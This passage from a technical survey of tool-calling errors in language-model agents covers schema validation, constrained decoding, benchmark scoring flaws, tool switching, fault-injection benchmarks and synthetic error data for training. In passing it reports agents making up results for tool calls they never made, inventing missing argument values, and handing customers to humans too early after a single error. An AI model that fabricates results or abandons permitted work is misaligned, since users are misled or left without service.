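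*Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing tool calls, goes further and uses a language model to judge whether each value is sensible. The model is prompted to apply common sense about ranges, with the example that an interest rate should lie between 0 and 1. However, it is given only the call and the tool's schema, not the conversation, and is instructed to accept a value when in doubt. It might flag $20,140 as too high for a phone repair, but it can't check that value against the $201.40 the customer stated.

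### What validation and constrained decoding can guarantee

Schema validators, such as the one in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), run much the same checks on a finished call as ToolScan. They catch missing required arguments and arguments with the wrong name or type, but not missing optional arguments, unwanted arguments that the schema permits, or wrong values of the right type.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, measured how many wrong calls a validator detects. They renamed arguments, added outdated examples to descriptions and distracting tools to the list, then ran Qwen3.5-9B on two benchmarks. The validator flagged 63 of 85 wrong calls on the first benchmark, which consists of conversations between several people, and 73 of 84 on a selection of single requests from BFCL. The other 22 and 11 calls were valid but wrong.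 These detection rates are probably higher than they would be for other kinds of errors, because renaming an argument tends to produce errors that a validator can detect.

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing invalid calls. ToolWeaver uses it for tool names, and OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes it for whole calls. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid, and at each step sets the probability of any token that would break the rules to zero. If the schema has one field called `value` and the model has written `{"val`, it can't open a second curly bracket. Training alone had brought OpenAI's model to 93% on a benchmark of complicated schemas, and the constraint raised this to 100%. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* also promises that the arguments Claude models write will match the schema. OpenAI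 warns that the model may still make mistakes in the values, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared small models with and without the constraint on simple BFCL requests.

| Model | Valid format, without → with (%) | Correct call, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5 → 100 | 52.0 → 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 → 100 | 55.5 → 55.5 |
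| Mistral-7B | 100 → 100 | 54.5 → 54.5 |

With the constraint, every call was valid, but more than 40% were still wrong by the benchmark's standard. Verma thinks Qwen's gain came from calls that already had the right content but were badly formatted.

The constraint can even hide an error. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, developers must mark every argument as required. If the agent starts to open a ticket before the customer has described her problem, it can't finish the call without writing a description. It therefore invents one, which doesn't cause the error message that a missing argument would have. Developers can avoid this by allowing the empty value `null`, provided the model uses it. They can also set minimum and maximum values, though OpenAI doesn't support these limits for fine-tuned models.

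Checking calls against a schema cannot catch every wrong argument, however good the schema is. Suppose one customer asks to pay $201.40 and another asks to pay $20,140, and the agent writes 20140 for both. The two calls are identical and use the same schema, so a check that looks only at the call and the schema must accept both or reject both, though only one is right. To tell them apart, a check needs the conversation or some record of what the customer owes.

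### Which inputs cause which errors

An agent takes its arguments from tool documents, the user's request and earlier tool results. Xiong and colleagues damaged each of these inputs in turn to see which errors followed. They first read through runs of ToolLLaMA, a model fine-tuned for tool use, and sorted the errors into five classes:

- Missing information: the call lacks an argument that the task needs.
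- Redundant information: the call contains a permitted argument that the user didn't ask for.
- Hallucinated name: the tool has no argument of that name.
- Specification mismatch: the value breaks the documented type, range or format.
- Task deviation: the value doesn't fit what the user wanted. The $20,140 payment belongs here.

They then collected 600 runs for each of four models as a reference and applied 15 changes to the inputs, which gave 9,000 altered runs per model. The changes were:

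- In the tool documents, they deleted the descriptions of required arguments, deleted the examples, substituted descriptions from unrelated tools, changed the data types, swapped two descriptions, or changed their order.
- In the request, they deleted the first or last detail, replaced details with complicated phrases, or added similar-looking noise.
- In the tool results, they replaced the field names with labels such as `Object_1`, put `ID_` in front of identifiers, rewrote the field names in camel case or with underscores, or cut off the end of the JSON.

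An altered run failed if its arguments differed from the reference. Agents often vary from one run to the next, but the published results don't include a failure rate for repeating the original runs. Rewriting field names with underscores should be nearly harmless, so the table gives the failure rate for that change in brackets as a rough baseline.

| Failure class (%) | Change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | ToolLLaMA-v2 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus |
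|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task deviation | Last detail deleted from request | 58.8 (18.8) | 55.2 (0.8) | 50.5 (19.3) | 44.3 (9.0) |
| Task deviation | Data types changed in documents | 46.0 (18.8) | 37.8 (0.8) | 49.0 (19.3) | 14.2 (9.0) |
| Specification mismatch | Data types changed in documents | 23.2 (2.5) | 21.5 (0.0) | 24.0 (1.5) | 20.5 (1.0) |
| Missing information | Descriptions deleted from documents | 9.7 (7.2) | 22.2 (0.7) | 15.3 (5.2) | 5.3 (3.5) |
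| Redundant information | Descriptions deleted from documents | 12.5 (4.5) | 5.0 (0.5) | 5.3 (4.0) | 2.8 (1.2) |
| Hallucinated name | Descriptions deleted from documents | 1.2 (1.3) | 0.2 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.2) | 3.0 (1.5) |

Incomplete requests did the most damage. When a detail was missing, the models usually made one up, and only 4–11% of their wrong values closely resembled the original. Each run had a single turn, so the models couldn't ask a user for the detail, and the figures don't show how often they would have. Some deletions did no harm because the request still gave the information in another form. For instance, a request that mentioned "Japanese language (ja)" was still clear without the "ja". Sometimes the model found another tool that could supply the missing detail.

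Wrong data types in the documents caused most of the specification mismatches. In these cases, a model could fail by following the altered document, because its call would no longer match the reference. Hallucinated names stayed below 4% however the documents were altered, so Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to the models.

Changes to the tool results had little effect compared with the baseline. The clearest exception was GPT-4o-mini with cut-off JSON, where specification mismatches rose to 7.3%. The models coped with odd formatting, but none of the changes replaced a correct value with a false one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would notice a tool returning the wrong price.

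More than half of the failed runs contained several classes of failure. Xiong and colleagues describe this as one failure leading to another, and found that redundant information was especially likely to occur with task deviation. But their evidence is a correlation, which arises partly because the definitions of the classes overlap. In one of their examples, the user wants the first three articles about dark matter, and the model adds the argument `id_list="0,1,2,3"`. That single argument is redundant, has the wrong format and deviates from the request.

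### Errors that come from the scoring

A benchmark can also count a good argument as wrong. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) tested nine models on 200 BFCL requests. In one test they reworded the requests without changing their meaning, and in the other they kept the wording but added related tools, raising the average number of tools from 2.7 to 5.6.

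The five open models lost 13–19% of their original scores when the wording changed, but 1–8% when the list grew. Among the closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 8% and 3% respectively, GPT-4o-mini 17% and 6%, and o1-mini 15% and 2%. The row for Claude 3.5 Haiku is unreliable because it has the same scores as GPT-4o-mini but different percentage losses.

Much of the larger loss seems to come from the scoring. One request was for the humidity in "Miami,Florida", which the reworded version changed to "Miami,FL". Models wrote "Miami, FL" as the location, but the benchmark accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". Mismatched values made up 70–90% of the errors on reworded requests, and Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that most of the failures reflect the scoring method. They don't report how many of the mismatched values were acceptable.

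Llama-3.1-70B made 7 errors on the original requests and 35 on the reworded ones. If 70–90% of the 35 were mismatched values, there were 25 to 31 of these and 4 to 10 errors of other kinds. If every mismatched value was acceptable, the true score on reworded requests would be 95–98%, against 96.5% on the originals, and the loss would disappear. If only half were acceptable, a loss of six to eight percentage points would remain.

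Adding tools causes smaller losses, but the evidence for them is clearer. One agent, asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, called a tool that returned the whole league table instead of one that took the team's name. Extra tools also led agents to call the right tool with wrong arguments. These errors made up 71% of the new failures for Qwen2.5-72B, but its net loss was only two requests out of 200, so the percentage is based on very few cases.

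Exact matching is also a problem for studies of training. A model fine-tuned on dialogues in the benchmark's style may learn to write "Miami, Florida" instead of "Miami, FL" and score higher without becoming more reliable.

### How one wrong identifier spreads

Suppose that customer C-1182 wants to pay for her finished repair. The agent swaps two digits of her ID in its first call.

| Step | What the agent does | Source of the value | Result |
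|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_ticket(requester_id="C-1128")` | None, since the customer wrote C-1182 | Another customer's ticket, T-4417 |
| 2 | `get_ticket_details(support_ticket_identifier="T-4417")` | Step 1 | A finished repair that costs $340 |
| 3 | `make_payment(payment_amount=340)` | Step 2 | A $340 charge to the wrong person's card |
| 4 | Tells the customer that her repair is paid for | Steps 2 and 3 | She learns about a stranger's repair |

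Only the first call contains a value without a source. In steps 2 and 3 the agent copies values correctly from earlier results, so a provenance check on either call would find nothing wrong. A count of argument errors would record one mistake, although all three calls concern the wrong customer.

If no customer had the ID C-1128, the search at step 1 would have found nobody and the chain would have stopped there. When IDs are sequential, almost any wrong ID matches a real account. A wrong ID is unlikely to match an account when IDs are long and random, so most silent errors of this kind become explicit ones.

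Longer tasks give the agent more chances to introduce such an error. If each call has an independent chance *e* of introducing a wrong value, the chance that at least one of *n* calls does so is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* = 2% and six calls, that is about 11%. An early error is usually worse than a late one because more calls depend on it. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that a single mistaken assumption can affect all the searching, planning and writing that follows.

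Models may also lose track of a value that changes over the course of a text. Verma gave Qwen3-8B texts of different lengths and asked it either to find planted strings or to follow a variable through six updates. The model found the strings in all 30 trials at every length, but its success at following the variable fell from 30 of 30 trials at about 2,000 tokens to 9 of 30 at 16,000. By analogy, a small model might correctly copy a ticket number from far back in a conversation, yet get the amount due wrong after a discount, a fee and a partial refund.

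A wrong argument can still affect later steps after the tool returns an error message. In Xiong and colleagues' example, the forum tool rejected `page_size`, but the model didn't correct the argument. It called a different tool for the list of boards, then a third for the board's catalogue, and then told the user that the threads were unavailable.

In the repair example, the agent might notice its mistake only at step 4, when the customer says she never owed $340. It would then have to trace the amount back to the ticket and the ticket back to the ID, repeat the search, and get the payment refunded, not just correct the last call. Dialogues with injected errors usually put the correction right after the wrong call, so a model trained on them gets little practice at going back several steps.

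## When an agent must change tools in the middle of a dialogue

Even after an agent picks the right tool and fills in its arguments correctly, it may have to drop that tool because the customer changes her goal, the operator changes the tool list, or the tool stops working. All three situations are called tool switching, but an agent that handles one well may handle another badly. A change of goal tests whether the agent follows the conversation, a change of list tests whether it uses the current list, and a failure tests whether it can judge how long the fault will last.

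In each situation, the agent can wrongly keep the old tool or wrongly change to a new one.

| Situation | Correct behaviour | Staying with the old tool | Switching without cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer is about to pay for a repair, then says the fault is back and she wants to report it instead | Drop the payment and call `create_support_ticket` with the ID she has already given | The agent charges her card | She wonders aloud about reporting a fault, decides against it and asks to pay. The agent opens a ticket |
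| The operator replaces `make_payment` with `send_payment_link` | Send a link. If the new tool hasn't arrived yet, tell her that payment isn't possible | The agent calls `make_payment`, which no longer exists | The operator adds `send_payment_link` but keeps `make_payment`. The agent sends a link although she asked it to charge her card |
| `get_ticket_details` is down all day, but `search_ticket` also shows each ticket's status | Retry, then read the status from `search_ticket` | The agent calls `get_ticket_details` ten times | After a single timeout, the agent relies on `search_ticket`, which lacks the description she asked about |

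If switching tools is the right choice in every test dialogue, the test can't detect the mistakes in the last column, and a model trained only on such dialogues may learn to make them.

### When the user changes her mind

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes goal switching, where the user changes her objective, from goal correction, where she adjusts or refines it. If she decides to report a fault instead of paying, she has switched goals and the agent needs a new tool. If she decides to pay $150 now instead of the full $201.40, the agent can use the same tool with a new argument, because she has only corrected her goal.

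Linguists hired for the project wrote CONFETTI's 109 conversations, with one person playing both the user and the agent. Six conversations were assigned goal switching as their difficulty, and seven were assigned goal correction. Amazon's Nova Pro did best of 11 models from 2024, scoring 41% on function calls overall. The paper gives no separate scores for the two categories, and six conversations of average length would contain only about 28 of the 506 calls.

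The scoring also doesn't measure the consequences of a missed switch, because the model gets the correct history before each call. If it charges the card after the customer has asked for a ticket, it loses credit for that call, but the history in the next test item shows the ticket already open. Alkhouli and colleagues acknowledge that a correct history can inflate scores on later turns.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's mistakes in place as the dialogue continues. A simulated customer works through a planned sequence of goals in banking, retail or airline tasks, and the benchmark records how the agent responds to each change of goal. The table shows the newly written tasks for two of these domains. The task score gives partial credit.

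| | Airline: changes recovered (%) | Airline: task score (%) | Retail: changes recovered (%) | Retail: task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 59.5 | 88.0 | 50.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2 | 69.9 | 89.5 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 51.3 |

Gemini often kept to the old plan for several turns. An agent counts as "recovered" if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't pass the customer to a human, even if it promises to open a ticket and then charges the card. This may be why GPT-4o recovered more often than Claude on airline tasks but scored lower. Some goal changes also come just after the agent has asked whether the customer needs anything else, when it has no unfinished plan to abandon.

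Newer models still have trouble when a user's request changes. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took tasks with known answers, made each one the user's final request, and wrote a conversation leading up to it. In one illustration, a user looks for a restaurant in New York, changes the location to Brooklyn, and later wants to book a table. The agent has to switch from the search tool to the booking tool and keep Brooklyn as the location.

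Each test conversation had two newly revealed details, two corrections and two changes of task. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, from 80% to 71% on database queries and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on the repairs, but that result reflects the test's cap on tool calls as much as the model's ability. GPT 5.1 reached the cap of 100 calls per turn, which the researchers had raised to 200 for two other models that tended to reach it.

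Long conversations are themselves harder for agents. In WildToolBench, Yu and colleagues found that Gemini-2.0-Thinking completed 78% of the first tasks in a dialogue and 50% of the fourth. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of length from that of abandoned requests. Its simulated users replaced some details and withdrew others before asking for the final answer. Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, scored between 34 and 45 percentage points lower on the hardest version of the test than when they received the final request directly. Qwen3.5-122B scored 78 out of 100 on direct requests, 73 in equally long conversations where nothing changed, and 47 when the request changed, so length explains only a small part of the loss.

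The results for tool calls were mixed. On 21 tasks from BFCL, Qwen scored 95% when users made no changes, in both short and long conversations, and 67% when they did, a difference of six tasks. But on 105 such tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose slightly, from 66% to 71%, as users abandoned more requests. A common mistake was putting the new value in the wrong argument, which is an argument error rather than a failure to switch tools.

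Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with live tools, in which partial credit fell from 70 to 59 out of 100 when the user never repeated the final request, but didn't fall when the user restated it at the end. The share of fully completed tasks was 19% in every case. A benchmark can therefore miss the problem if its simulated customers sum up what they want.

In a separate experiment, keeping an up-to-date list of what the user wanted raised Qwen's score from 37 to 47, though a plain recap of the conversation did about as well. Even a perfectly accurate list raised the score only to 55, compared with 78 for a direct request. The abandoned requests were still in the conversation and continued to cause errors even though the agent had the right list.

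Agents also commonly make the opposite mistake of changing course when they should not. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), users proposed a change and then rejected it, so the agent should have carried on as before. Merely mentioning the change could disrupt the task, including in tool calls.

Users who wander off topic cause a similar problem. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated four kinds of difficult user: those who digress, lose patience, send incomplete messages, or request something that no tool can do. Digressions lowered success the most, by an average of 29% of its original level across five models and two benchmarks. Agents more often failed to make a required tool call. Part of the loss comes from the set-up, because the simulated users complained whenever the agent ignored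 a digression, and the agent had only 30 steps to finish.

Training on successful dialogues helps less with changing goals than with other difficulties. In *Trajectory2Task*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated retail tasks in which the customer leaves out details, changes her goal or wants something impossible. They then fine-tuned two small models on 2,872 successful dialogues.

| Type of task | Qwen3-4B, before → after (%) | Qwen3-8B, before → after (%) |
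|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7 → 72.0 | 69.0 → 73.6 |
| Details left out | 25.9 → 68.6 | 56.0 → 69.6 |
| Goal changes | 48.3 → 58.5 | 58.5 → 61.8 |
| Impossible request | 39.7 → 57.8 | 34.0 → 57.6 |

Wang and colleagues write that the gains were largest for changing and impossible requests, but their results show the smallest gain on changing goals for both models. In some of the 279 test tasks with changing goals, the customer only adds a second request, so the agent does not have to abandon the first.

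### When the tool isn't there

An agent whose tool has disappeared should say so, do whatever it still can, and use a replacement if the operator supplies one. The tests with uncooperative users come closest to checking whether an agent says that it lacks a tool. In one example from Shim and colleagues, a traveller asks for a window seat, but the booking tool has no argument for seats. The agent should book the train and decline the seat request.

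Requests of this kind lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on 89 booking tasks from 93% to 89% and Qwen3-235B's from 78% to 62%. Several models repeatedly fetched the same tool documentation. Qwen3-235B rarely did that, but it made up results for calls it had never made. A customer would notice the repeated fetching as a delay, but an invented result would look like a real booking.

Fine-tuning only on cooperative users left agents poorly prepared for difficult ones. A 3-billion-parameter model trained that way succeeded with 92% of cooperative users but only 61% of those who wanted an unavailable service. Shim and colleagues then added dialogues with all four kinds of difficult user, including examples in which the agent should not call a tool. Success rose to 94% with cooperative users and 86% with those who wanted an unavailable service.

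These dialogues never supply the missing tool, so they don't show whether an agent would start using it once it became available. Some synthetic training data covers that case. In dialogues by Khandelwal and colleagues, for example, the user supplies a hidden schema. *IACM-RL* (2026) also describes marking a tool as missing so that the agent has to ask.

### Why always retrying can look robust

When `get_ticket_details` times out, the agent can't tell from the error message whether the tool will work on the next call or stay down all day. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under this uncertainty by adding faults to the tools of existing benchmarks, including tau²-bench, BFCL and the retail tasks from *Trajectory2Task*.

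Each call to a working tool has a 60% chance of a clean response and a 40% chance of one of nine faults. Six of the faults, with a combined chance of 26%, prevent the call from running and return an error message: timeouts, rate limits, server errors, malformed responses, authentication errors and schema drift (the tool's expected fields seem to have changed). The other three, with a combined chance of 14%, let the call run but silently alter the response by removing data, returning old values or changing a number by 10–25%.

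If all faults were random, an agent could get past every explicit fault by repeating the failed call, without reading the error message. With independent faults, a working tool would return an error message three times in a row less than 2% of the time (0.26³). Bench2Robust also limits random faults to two in a row on the same tool and five per dialogue, so a third attempt always gets a clean response. An agent that only retried would look robust, but it would keep calling a tool that was really down until it ran out of steps.

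Chen, Nguyen and colleagues therefore decide in advance what each dialogue requires:

- In a retry episode, the original tools keep working apart from random faults.
- In a switch episode, one tool stays blocked throughout, but another route to the same result exists.
- In an unsolvable episode, every route stays blocked, and the agent should stop and pass the customer on.

An agent could choose between retrying a tool and trying a substitute by estimating the probability that the tool is down. Suppose a tool is down for the whole dialogue with probability *b*, and a working tool returns an error with probability *q*. After *k* errors in a row, the probability that the tool is down is *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*q*^*k*). With made-up values of *b* = 10% and *q* = 26%, that is 30% after one error, 62% after two and 86% after three. For a lookup, it makes sense to retry once and then try a substitute.

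The same rule is dangerous for payments. In Bench2Robust, a call that returns an error message has never run, so repeating it is safe. But a real payment can go through before the connection times out, and Chen, Nguyen and colleagues note that they don't simulate such cases. Training in their environment therefore gives a model no reason to check whether the first payment succeeded.

The random faults also include some that would usually persist in practice. Repeating a call often clears an authentication error in this test, but expired credentials would still be expired on the second call. In one of the paper's examples of good switching, the agent receives a schema-drift message from the order-details tool and immediately changes to a tool that lists all the customer's orders. The message matches one of the random faults, so repeating the call would probably have worked too.

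### How much faults cost, and what helps

Seven models attempted ten sets of tasks with and without faults. Scores were lower with faults in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set. The largest drop was 46.7 points, when Qwen3-4B fell from 71.9% to 25.2% on ordinary retail tasks. The one exception, Qwen3-8B on 50 airline tasks, was within the noise, as were several of the small drops. Strong models also did worse with faults. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, fell from 81.5% to 54.5% on BFCL.

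Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tried two remedies. One is a memory, a block of text added to the agent's instructions. It lists substitute tools, rules such as "retry at least once" and "check that the substitute returned every field you need", and an estimated probability of recovery for each combination of tool and fault. If α past dialogues succeeded after a given fault and β failed, the estimate is α/(α + β). This measures how often the whole task succeeded, not how often a retry worked.

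The other remedy is reinforcement learning on 937 retail tasks. Completing a task earns the full reward, reduced for long dialogues. An incomplete attempt earns at most 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent took. Making the same call three times halves the reward, and making it four times removes the reward entirely. Training started with retry episodes and gradually added the other two kinds. The memory stayed in the prompt throughout because the untrained model recovered too rarely to learn from its own successes.

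The table gives success rates on 402 retail tasks kept out of training. The third column adds five substitute tools to the standard set.

| | 4B, no faults (%) | 4B, faults (%) | 4B, faults and extra tools (%) | 8B, faults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| With RL | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 | 37.4 |
| With memory | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 | 39.3 |
| With both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 | 41.4 |

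The memory helped the 4B model more than twice as much as RL did, and neither remedy noticeably reduced accuracy when there were no faults. Even with both remedies, faults made the model fail about 23 more tasks in every 100. The gains were smaller when faults were rarer. With 95% of calls free of faults, the original model reached 53% and the model with both remedies reached 62%.

The RL model scored 26.4% without the memory at test time, but it had trained with the memory. Standard SFT and a standard form of RL, neither using the memory, stayed within one point of the original model's 23.2% on the full set of 1,339 tasks. Each model comes from a single training run, so the repeated evaluations don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

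During the test, the researchers updated the memory's recovery odds after every dialogue, based on whether the benchmark had marked the dialogue a success. A deployed agent rarely gets this feedback, but the memory still reached 37.8% on the full set of tasks without the updates. The list of substitutes and the rules, with no prior data on the odds, achieved 33.7%, while the odds alone achieved only 24.9%, so most of the benefit came from information that a developer could write by hand.

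### Results by type of fault

The breakdown for the 4B model, without the extra tools, shows where each remedy helped.

| Fault | Chance per call (%) | Original model (%) | With memory (%) | With memory and RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 6 | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Rate limit | 5 | 15.2 | 33.1 | 40.5 |
| Server error | 5 | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Malformed response | 4 | 11.5 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
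| Authentication error | 3 | 13.5 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| Schema drift | 3 | 14.9 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Missing data (silent) | 5 | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Old data (silent) | 4 | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| Wrong data (silent) | 5 | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

The memory helped most with timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, where the message shows that something has failed and the rules specify what to do. It did little for old data and lowered the score for wrong data by 4.6 points. Advice about when to retry is little help if the agent hasn't noticed a fault. Adding RL to the memory helped most with authentication errors, schema drift and wrong data, raising each score by 10 to 13 points. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues describe this pattern but do not present it as evidence that the two remedies work through different mechanisms.

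The original model did better with silent faults than with explicit ones, but not necessarily because it detected them. A silent fault lets the call run, so a cancelled order stays cancelled even if the response contains a wrong number, whereas an explicit fault stops the call. The original model also tended to give up at the first error message. In one of the paper's examples, it completed two of a customer's three requests, got a single schema error on the third, and transferred her to a human. In another, it transferred the customer after its first call.

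### Why nobody scored the decision to stop

The unsolvable episodes appeared only in training. On the underlying benchmarks, agents get credit only for completing the task, so an agent that correctly stops would score zero, the same as one that retried until it ran out of steps or falsely told the customer that her order was cancelled.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues didn't add a reward for stopping because they feared that the model would learn to stop too early. Handing a customer over is much easier than recovering from a fault, so a model rewarded for it might also do it in solvable episodes. During training, the 4B model handed over 24% of dialogues before unsolvable episodes were introduced and 33% afterwards. The increase doesn't show whether it handed over the right ones, and the researchers don't claim that it learned to stop correctly.

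Shim and colleagues removed eight tasks in which the right solution was to transfer the customer to a human, because agents did this far too often when users were difficult. Keeping the tasks would have given agents credit for giving up.

A fair test would include both solvable and unsolvable episodes and score whether the agent stops in each. The infeasible tasks in *Trajectory2Task* come close, since the agent passes only if it takes the required diagnostic steps and avoids every forbidden action. But the obstacle in those tasks is a company policy or the state of an order, not a broken tool.

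### How far the training transfers

The RL model had trained only on retail tasks. Without the memory, it scored 33.4% on airline tasks with faults, compared with 30.7% for the original model, and 15.0% on BFCL, compared with 13.5%. These gains amount to about 16 of 584 airline tasks and 3 of 200 BFCL dialogues, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between runs. On telecom tasks, the difference was one task out of 114.

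Adding a memory written for the new domain increased the gains to 9.0 points on airline tasks and 5.0 on BFCL. The original model gained 5.9 and 3.0 points with the same memory and no RL.

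## How errors are written into synthetic training dialogues

In Bench2Robust, the faults come from the tools, so an agent can encounter one without having done anything wrong. Training a model to recover from its own wrong calls requires dialogues that contain such calls. Khandelwal and colleagues publish their algorithms for producing these dialogues, so readers can work out what kinds of error the training data contain and how often each occurs.

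### Starting from a correct dialogue

In ToolWeave, a developer names a field, such as customer support or insurance, and a language model writes schemas for 20 to 30 imaginary tools, so no working software is needed. The model starts with basic tools, uses Wikipedia and Wikidata to cover more of the field, makes the arguments more complicated, and adds tools that use each other's results. ToolWeave then searches for sequences in which one tool's output can serve as the next tool's input. A language model writes a user goal for each sequence and rates how well the goal fits the sequence, and ToolWeave discards poor matches.

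Next, the program plans the dialogue step by step, including the source of every argument. Language models play the customer, the agent and the tools according to this plan. A dialogue contains 3.2 tool calls on average, and each training set has about 3,200 dialogues.

ToolWeave adds errors last, when the dialogue already has an intended call at every step. The program can then insert a wrong call before one of these calls and use the original call as the correction.

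### What the injected errors look like

Suppose customer C-1182 asks to pay for her finished repair. In the correct dialogue, the agent finds her ticket, reads the price and charges her card. The table shows that dialogue beside two altered copies.

| Original | Copy with a schema violation | Copy with a cascading failure |
|---|---|---|
| She gives her ID and asks to pay | Same | Same |
| Nothing | `search_ticket(requester_id=1182)` returns an error: the ID must be text | `make_payment()` returns an error: the amount is missing |
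| Nothing | Nothing | `get_ticket_details()` returns an error: the ticket number is missing |
| `search_ticket(requester_id="C-1182")` returns T-5602 | Same | Same |
| `get_ticket_details(support_ticket_identifier="T-5602")` returns a price of $201.40 | Same | Same |
| `make_payment(payment_amount=201.40)` returns a confirmation | Same | Same |
| The agent tells her that the repair is paid for | Same | Same |

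To create a **schema violation**, the program takes a valid call and removes a required argument, changes a value's type, or substitutes a value that isn't on the permitted list, such as "urgent" for `urgency_level`. The simulated tool returns a standard error message, and the agent repeats the call correctly.

A **cascading failure** needs at least three calls in a row. The program works backwards from the last call to the second, each time inserting a faulty version of the call that lacks the value it should have received from the previous one. It follows each faulty call with an error message about the missing input. A sequence of *n* calls therefore becomes *n* − 1 failures followed by *n* correct calls. Despite the name, no error spreads from one call to the next. Each faulty call fails immediately with an error message, whereas the swapped digits in a customer's ID led to a charge on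 a stranger's card with no error message.

An **out-of-order call** is a smaller version of the same thing. The agent calls `get_ticket_details` before it has a ticket number, gets an error about the missing dependency, and then makes the calls in the right order.

For a **wrong tool**, the program looks for one that is easy to confuse with the right one. It combines Sentence-BERT, a model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, with Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. In the repair dialogue, the agent might search for tickets a second time before calling `get_ticket_details`. Of the errors the modules produce, the unhelpful result of that search is the closest to a silent error.

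In the **missing tool** case, the program hides a tool that the plan requires. The agent says it can't take the payment, the customer sends the schema for `make_payment`, and the agent charges her card. The agent makes no mistake, so this is a tool-list perturbation. It is also the least realistic of the five, since few customers would paste a tool schema into a support chat.

None of these modules gives an argument a plausible but wrong value. ToolWeave produces errors like the $20,140 payment only by accident.

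### Which errors end up in the training set

For each dialogue, the injection algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the original to the training set.
2. With probability *p*, it makes a copy to alter. The paper gives no value for *p*.
3. With probability 0.3, it tries to insert a cascading failure. If that fails, it tries an out-of-order call, and if that fails too, a wrong tool.
4. If the copy still contains no injected error, it tries a schema violation.
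5. If an injection has worked, it adds the copy to the training set.

The algorithm inserts a schema violation into 70% of the copies without trying any other error first, and into others because the more complex errors didn't fit. It tries to insert a wrong tool only in dialogues where it could insert neither a cascading failure nor an out-of-order call. The repair dialogue has three calls that depend on each other, so in step 3 it would get a cascading failure rather than a wrong tool.

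Let *c* be the share of dialogues that allow a cascading failure, *o* the share of the rest that allow an out-of-order call, and *w* the share of those left that have a confusable tool. If every attempted schema violation works, wrong tools make up 0.3(1 − *c*)(1 − *o*)*w* of the injected errors. With made-up values of *c* = 20%, *o* = 60% and *w* = 50%, that is about 5%, compared with 75% for schema violations. The wrong-tool errors would also occur only in the simplest dialogues, because Khandelwal and colleagues designed ToolWeave to produce calls that depend on each other. The missing-tool module doesn't appear in the algorithm, so its share is unknown.

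This mix of errors differs greatly from the ones Huang and colleagues recorded for GPT-4o, which were mostly wrong choices among existing tools. Smaller models do break schemas more often, but an agent with constrained decoding can't make most of these schema errors. The training is useful to such an agent mainly if it teaches a general habit of reading error messages and trying again.

Because the originals are kept, altered copies make up at most half of the training set even with *p* = 1, and the model also trains on many tasks that go well from the start. If every dialogue contained an error, the model could learn that a task normally begins with one.

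### Letting a language model make the mistakes

Rules can only produce errors that their designers thought of. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) let a language model make the mistakes instead. Their system, DiGiT-TC, also simulates its tools. It first writes a sequence of calls, then a user request that those calls would fulfil.

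To add an error, the program has a model predict the next call from the conversation. If the prediction differs from the reference call, the program uses another prompt to generate a hint that would help a student correct the mistake. The program then inserts the predicted call, followed by the hint as the tool's response and then the reference call. In one example, the agent logs a calorie intake of 0, the tool's response is a hint that the count should reflect actual intake, and the agent then logs 2,120.

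This method can produce wrong values, which ToolWeave's rules cannot. If the predicting model wrote 20140 for $201.40, the training dialogue would contain that error and its correction. However, the tool might respond that the amount should be in dollars, while a real payment system would confirm the charge. Crouse and colleagues assume that an error message is meant to point the model towards the right answer, but real tools often return only "Bad request" or give no sign of an error. Because the hint reveals an error that would otherwise be silent, the model practises following good advice but not noticing a mistake without it.

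A call that differs from the reference call isn't always wrong. If the reference has "Miami, Florida" and the model predicts "Miami, FL", a program that treats the difference as an error could teach the model to correct a valid call. ToolWeave's rules avoid this problem because a missing required argument or a number in a text field is wrong by definition.

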